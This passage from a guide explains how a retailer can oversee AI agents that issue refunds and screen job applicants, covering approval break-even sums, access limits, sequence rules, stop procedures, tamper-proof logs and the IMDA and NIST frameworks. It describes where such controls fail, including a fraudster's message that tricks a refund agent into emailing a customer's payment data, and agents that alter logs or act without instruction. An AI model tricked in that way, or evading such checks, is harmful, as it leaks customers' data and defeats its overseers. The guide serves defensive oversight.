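The 0.8% is the share of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which mostly reflects other kinds of work, so the retailer has to count its own irreversible actions. Its 1,000 daily refunds alone are 5% of the total, and approving them all would take 50 hours, or nearly seven people. It gets down to 160 approvals a day only by holding refunds until the evening, so that staff can still cancel the small ones and don't need to approve them first. Those 160 might be 50 large refunds and 110 job rejections.

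The number of reviewers needed depends on how long each review takes as well as how many reviews there are. If reading an application properly takes ten minutes instead of three, the same 160 reviews take about 27 hours and need more than three people.

Relying on one reviewer also leaves no cover for illness or busy days. IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when no approver is available. This is right for payments, provided someone monitors how long requests wait, because the retailer may owe the customer her money within 14 days. If the queue grows while the time per decision shrinks, the reviewer is clearing requests without reading them.

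### When approval pays for itself

An approval is worth its cost when

p × d × L > r,

where p is the chance that the action causes harm, d the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, L the loss from one harmful action, and r the cost of one review.

If an engineer costs $60 an hour, each 20-second review of a coding agent's command costs about $0.33. The smallest loss that justifies a review is that cost divided by the product of the chance that the command is harmful and the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful command. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the potential loss must exceed about $24,500. If they catch half, it must exceed about $6,700. Few commands could do that much damage, so the engineer should review only those that could.

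The retailer can set its refund limit with the same rule. If 1% of refunds are bad, reviewers catch a third of those, and a three-minute check costs 75p in wages, the check saves more than it costs only on refunds above £225. On a £35 refund, it prevents about 12p of loss on average, roughly a sixth of its cost. The limit falls as reviewers catch more bad refunds, so if clearer screens raised the catch rate to two-thirds, it would be about £113.

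The rule leaves out three costs that can change the answer.

Reviewers sometimes refuse valid refund requests. If they refuse 2% of them and each mistake costs £10 to put right, each review costs another 20p on average, and the limit rises to about £285.

An earlier check may already have stopped most of the harm. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, people caught only 6 that the classifier missed. If the same rate applies to the engineer's commands, adding human approval to the classifier is worth the cost only if a harmful command would cost at least about $585,000.

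The rule also relies on averages, so it needs an exception for losses that would close the business. An action that risks such a loss should require a person's approval even when the chance is tiny, just as people insure their houses although the average premium exceeds the average claim.

The chance of harm is usually the least reliable number. For an agent with no recorded accidents, the retailer can use the upper limit from its random samples, which errs on the side of more review. If the rule then justifies more approvals than the staff can handle, hiring another reviewer would pay for itself. The retailer needs to recalculate the limit whenever tests of reviewers give a new catch rate.

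### Where the law requires a person anyway

The sum counts only the retailer's losses. A wrongly rejected applicant loses a job, while the retailer may lose almost nothing because it can hire someone else. If only the retailer's losses count, reviewing her application would rarely be worth the expense. Laws that require human involvement protect people whose losses the deployer's calculation leaves out.

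The retailer therefore has to decide how to handle a few actions before it does any calculations. These include job rejections in Dublin that fall outside the GDPR's narrow exceptions, dismissals in Los Angeles, and any decision that a supplier's terms require a person to review.

In these cases the sum can't justify removing the review or shortening it to a 20-second click, since a token check doesn't count as a review. The retailer should budget for the time a recruiter needs to read the application.

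Some laws require human involvement without requiring a person to approve each action. The retailer needs staff to reconsider rejections in Britain when applicants ask and, from December 2027, someone to oversee the hiring agent in Dublin. The staffing plan should include these duties even though they don't add to the approval queue.

### Limiting access and spending

Limits matter most for the 19,840 actions a day that nobody approves. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's tools and data, making its access temporary, and never giving it more access than the person who authorised it has. It also prefers limits that software enforces over written instructions. If the refund agent's login has no permission to change bank details, the agent can't change them even when it misreads its instructions or a customer's message tricks it.

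Terminal 3, a data privacy company, sets tight limits on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total payout at base salaries plus a margin. Hardware checks each action against the authorisation and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent sees only reference codes, never salaries or bank details.

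Refunds vary more than salaries, so a single ceiling works less well for them. On a normal day the retailer pays out about £35,000. A daily cap of £45,000 would stop a sudden surge in refunds, but not a fault that wrongly pays an extra £1,050 a day. To catch slow losses like that, the retailer also needs to check a sample of refunds.

Staff should try to get the agent to break its limits before launch. In another of IMDA's cases, testers at the property company City Developments logged in as seven users with different access rights and, as each one, asked the company's agent indirect questions about data that user wasn't allowed to see. A limit is probably too loose if the agent has never come near it, and too tight if staff raise it every week.

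### Rules for sequences of actions

Actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the refund agent may read payment records, which it needs for refunds, and may send emails. It gets a message in a customer's name, reads her payment record, and emails a summary to an address in the message. If a fraudster wrote the message, the agent has leaked her data. A reviewer who saw only the email might approve it, and a reviewer who saw only the lookup would approve that too.

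Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the object to control is the agent's whole path, meaning the series of steps it has taken on a task. An instruction in the prompt makes a bad path less likely but can't prevent it. Access control does prevent actions, but it ignores what came before, so it must either allow all emails or none. They propose a set of rules that run before every step. Each rule takes four inputs:

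1. which agent is acting
2. the steps it has already taken
3. the step it proposes
4. relevant facts about what the organisation's other agents have done

The rule returns a score from 0 to 1, the estimated chance that the proposed step breaks it. Software then lets the step go ahead, pauses the work (for example, to ask a person), or blocks the step and ends the task.

For the retailer, rules of this kind could be simple:

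- After opening payment details, the agent may email only the address on the order.
- Refunds to one card that total more than £225 in a month need approval. Seven refunds of £35 would trigger this rule, although each is far below the limit.
- The agent must stop after 40 steps on one request.
- The hiring agent may not use anything that came from the refund agent's fraud labels, even through a third agent.

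The last rule needs the fourth input, because neither agent's own steps would reveal the problem.

When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores s₁ to sₙ into the chance that the step breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ).

If ten rules each score a step at 5%, the formula gives a combined score of about 40%, which might block the step even though no single rule would. The formula's designers acknowledge this problem. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so two rules triggered by the same sensitive file count the same risk twice.

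Kaptein and colleagues would set the thresholds from a risk budget, the average number of rule-breaking tasks the organisation will tolerate. The software should allow as much useful work as it can within that budget, since blocking every action would prevent all violations but make the agent useless. The idea is sensible but not yet usable as a precise control, because the scores would have to match real violation rates, and Kaptein and colleagues say the data to check this don't exist at the necessary scale. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which develops software of this kind.

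Yes-or-no rules like the retailer's avoid most of the difficulty. Kaptein and colleagues advise running a new rule first in a mode that only flags violations, to see how much ordinary work it would have blocked. The rules can miss actions if the agent can write and run its own code, because a script may contain fifty actions and appear as one step. Such an agent also needs a sandbox.

Sequence rules also improve approvals because the software can show the reviewer which earlier step triggered the request ("the agent opened this customer's payment record") instead of the full log. Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as one step the rules can require.

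### Appointing someone who can stop the agent

Stopping an agent can mean pausing new tasks, cancelling its logins or shutting it down, and the person on duty has to know which to use. IMDA suggests that staff can review minor alerts at a scheduled time, but that a serious alert should halt the agent until someone has assessed it.

The retailer should let many people stop the agent but only a few restart it. A shift supervisor who stops it by mistake interrupts refunds for an hour, but one who has to find a director first may act too late. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST and two American security agencies published ten practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include running drills, having ways to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly, and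 resuming work only when leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that staff should first confirm that they have contained the agent. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test agents, but a shop can use the same precautions.

A drill often exposes problems that are hard to see in a written procedure. Payments already in the queue may still go out after the agent has stopped, or the only person with the password may be on holiday. Staff may hesitate to stop the agent because they have no other way to do the work. Handling a day's refunds by hand would take about nine people, and IMDA warns that employees can forget how to do a job that agents have taken over. The retailer needs a few people who still process refunds regularly, and a rule that puts the oldest claims first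 while the agent is off.

### Keeping logs

The log should show what the agent asked to do, what data it used, which rule allowed or stopped it, who approved it and how long that person took. It should also record the versions of the model and the rules. It can include the agent's own explanation, though that is weak evidence.

The agent must not be able to change or delete its log. Parnes recommends this, and also recommends keeping logs for a long time because some incidents took 72 days or more to surface. A retailer that deletes its logs after 30 days would have nothing to investigate in such a case. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems is sensible for other agents too.

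Keeping the log for a long time is risky because it holds the customer data that the retailer is trying to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting the log in two. The retailer could keep the record of actions and decisions for years and give auditors broad access to it. It would delete the messages and files sooner and let only investigators read them.

To test the log, someone who didn't build the agent can pick a refund from last month and try to reconstruct what happened from it. If they have to ask the vendor, the log isn't good enough.

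### Reassessing when a supplier adds abilities

A supplier can change an assistant overnight from drafting emails to sending them. The retailer's list, sorting and limits would then be out of date. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review, such as a new model, a changed tool, odd behaviour or a new law. A reworded instruction might need a quick check, while a new model or more autonomy needs a full one.

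The retailer can accept updates automatically or hold them until someone has read the release notes. Holding them is safer for agents that pay or reject people, though it can delay security fixes. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents that come with bought software to that software, so a new feature can't reach the company's other systems unless MSD allows it.

Software can take a digital fingerprint of an agent's instructions and tools, as Kaptein and colleagues propose, and block the agent from starting if the fingerprint has changed. This detects a tool that an employee adds without telling anyone. It may not detect that a vendor has replaced the model but kept its name, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of such changes.

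It is best to give agents new abilities in stages. Singapore's government technology agency first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies. A log entry for a tool that isn't on the approved list is a clear sign that a review was missed.

### How Singapore's framework compares with NIST's work

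Singapore's framework covers almost all of these steps. IMDA updated it in May and June 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. An organisation remains legally accountable for its agents whether or not it follows the framework, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA's guidance is weakest on deciding how much to review. Its examples of irreversible actions that might need approval include making payments and sending communications, which, read literally, cover nearly everything the refund agent does. IMDA concedes that people can't continuously oversee every agent's work at scale, but it gives no method for choosing which of these actions to review. The break-even rule can provide one. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how fast they respond, but this doesn't replace testing reviewers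 with planted errors.

NIST has concentrated on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises principles that NIST published on 27 October. An agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that is easy to withdraw. People should get involved when the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it has yet to publish its detailed guide. Following an executive order, NIST now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for the older term may miss these documents.

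NIST is more sceptical of approvals than IMDA. @IT's Japanese report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes NIST's August warning about approval fatigue. As one alternative, NIST pointed to a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves beforehand and the agent can't go beyond. Terminal 3's payroll authorisation works much the same way.

IMDA and NIST agree on giving agents separate identities and minimal access, and on keeping records that agents can't alter. A deployer will find IMDA's framework more useful for assigning people to oversight, and NIST's principles more useful for asking a vendor how the agent logs in.

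### When oversight uses up the savings

If people check every refund, the agent saves only about 17 hours a day. Spending another minute on each note to the customer would eliminate that saving, and the retailer would still be paying for the agent.

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, accepts a similar burden for an agent that answers questions from the public. Its employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them, to filter out attempts to trick it. This is practical for a showcase with few visitors, but not for a retailer with 1,000 requests a day. The company expects to drop the check as the agent improves.

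Automation is still very useful under human oversight when checking the work is much quicker than doing it. At Bank of Singapore, software reads tax filings, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Staff validate the draft and make every decision, but the bank can still save time because assembling the memo is a large part of the work.

Where checking is slow, the retailer can narrow the task, for example by letting the agent pay refunds only when the courier has already recorded the parcel as lost or damaged. This makes mistakes rarer and checks shorter. Some of those cases may not need an agent. IMDA notes that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better, and a simple rule could refund every parcel the courier reports as lost.

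The hiring agent is the harder case. If the recruiter needs ten minutes to read a rejected application properly, with or without the agent, it saves her time only on the applicants it invites. Suppose 130 people apply in a day and the agent recommends rejecting 110. She saves a little over three hours on the 20 it invites, but reading the other 110 still takes about 18 hours. Cutting her reading to three minutes per application would save far more time, but the retailer could justify that only if tests showed that she still caught the wrong rejections.

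The retailer could instead have the agent handle the tasks around the decision, such as confirming that applications have arrived and offering interview times to the people she has chosen. Mistakes in these tasks are easy to correct, and the tasks don't involve evaluating anyone. If the agent then saves too little to cover its licence and upkeep, the retailer shouldn't deploy it.
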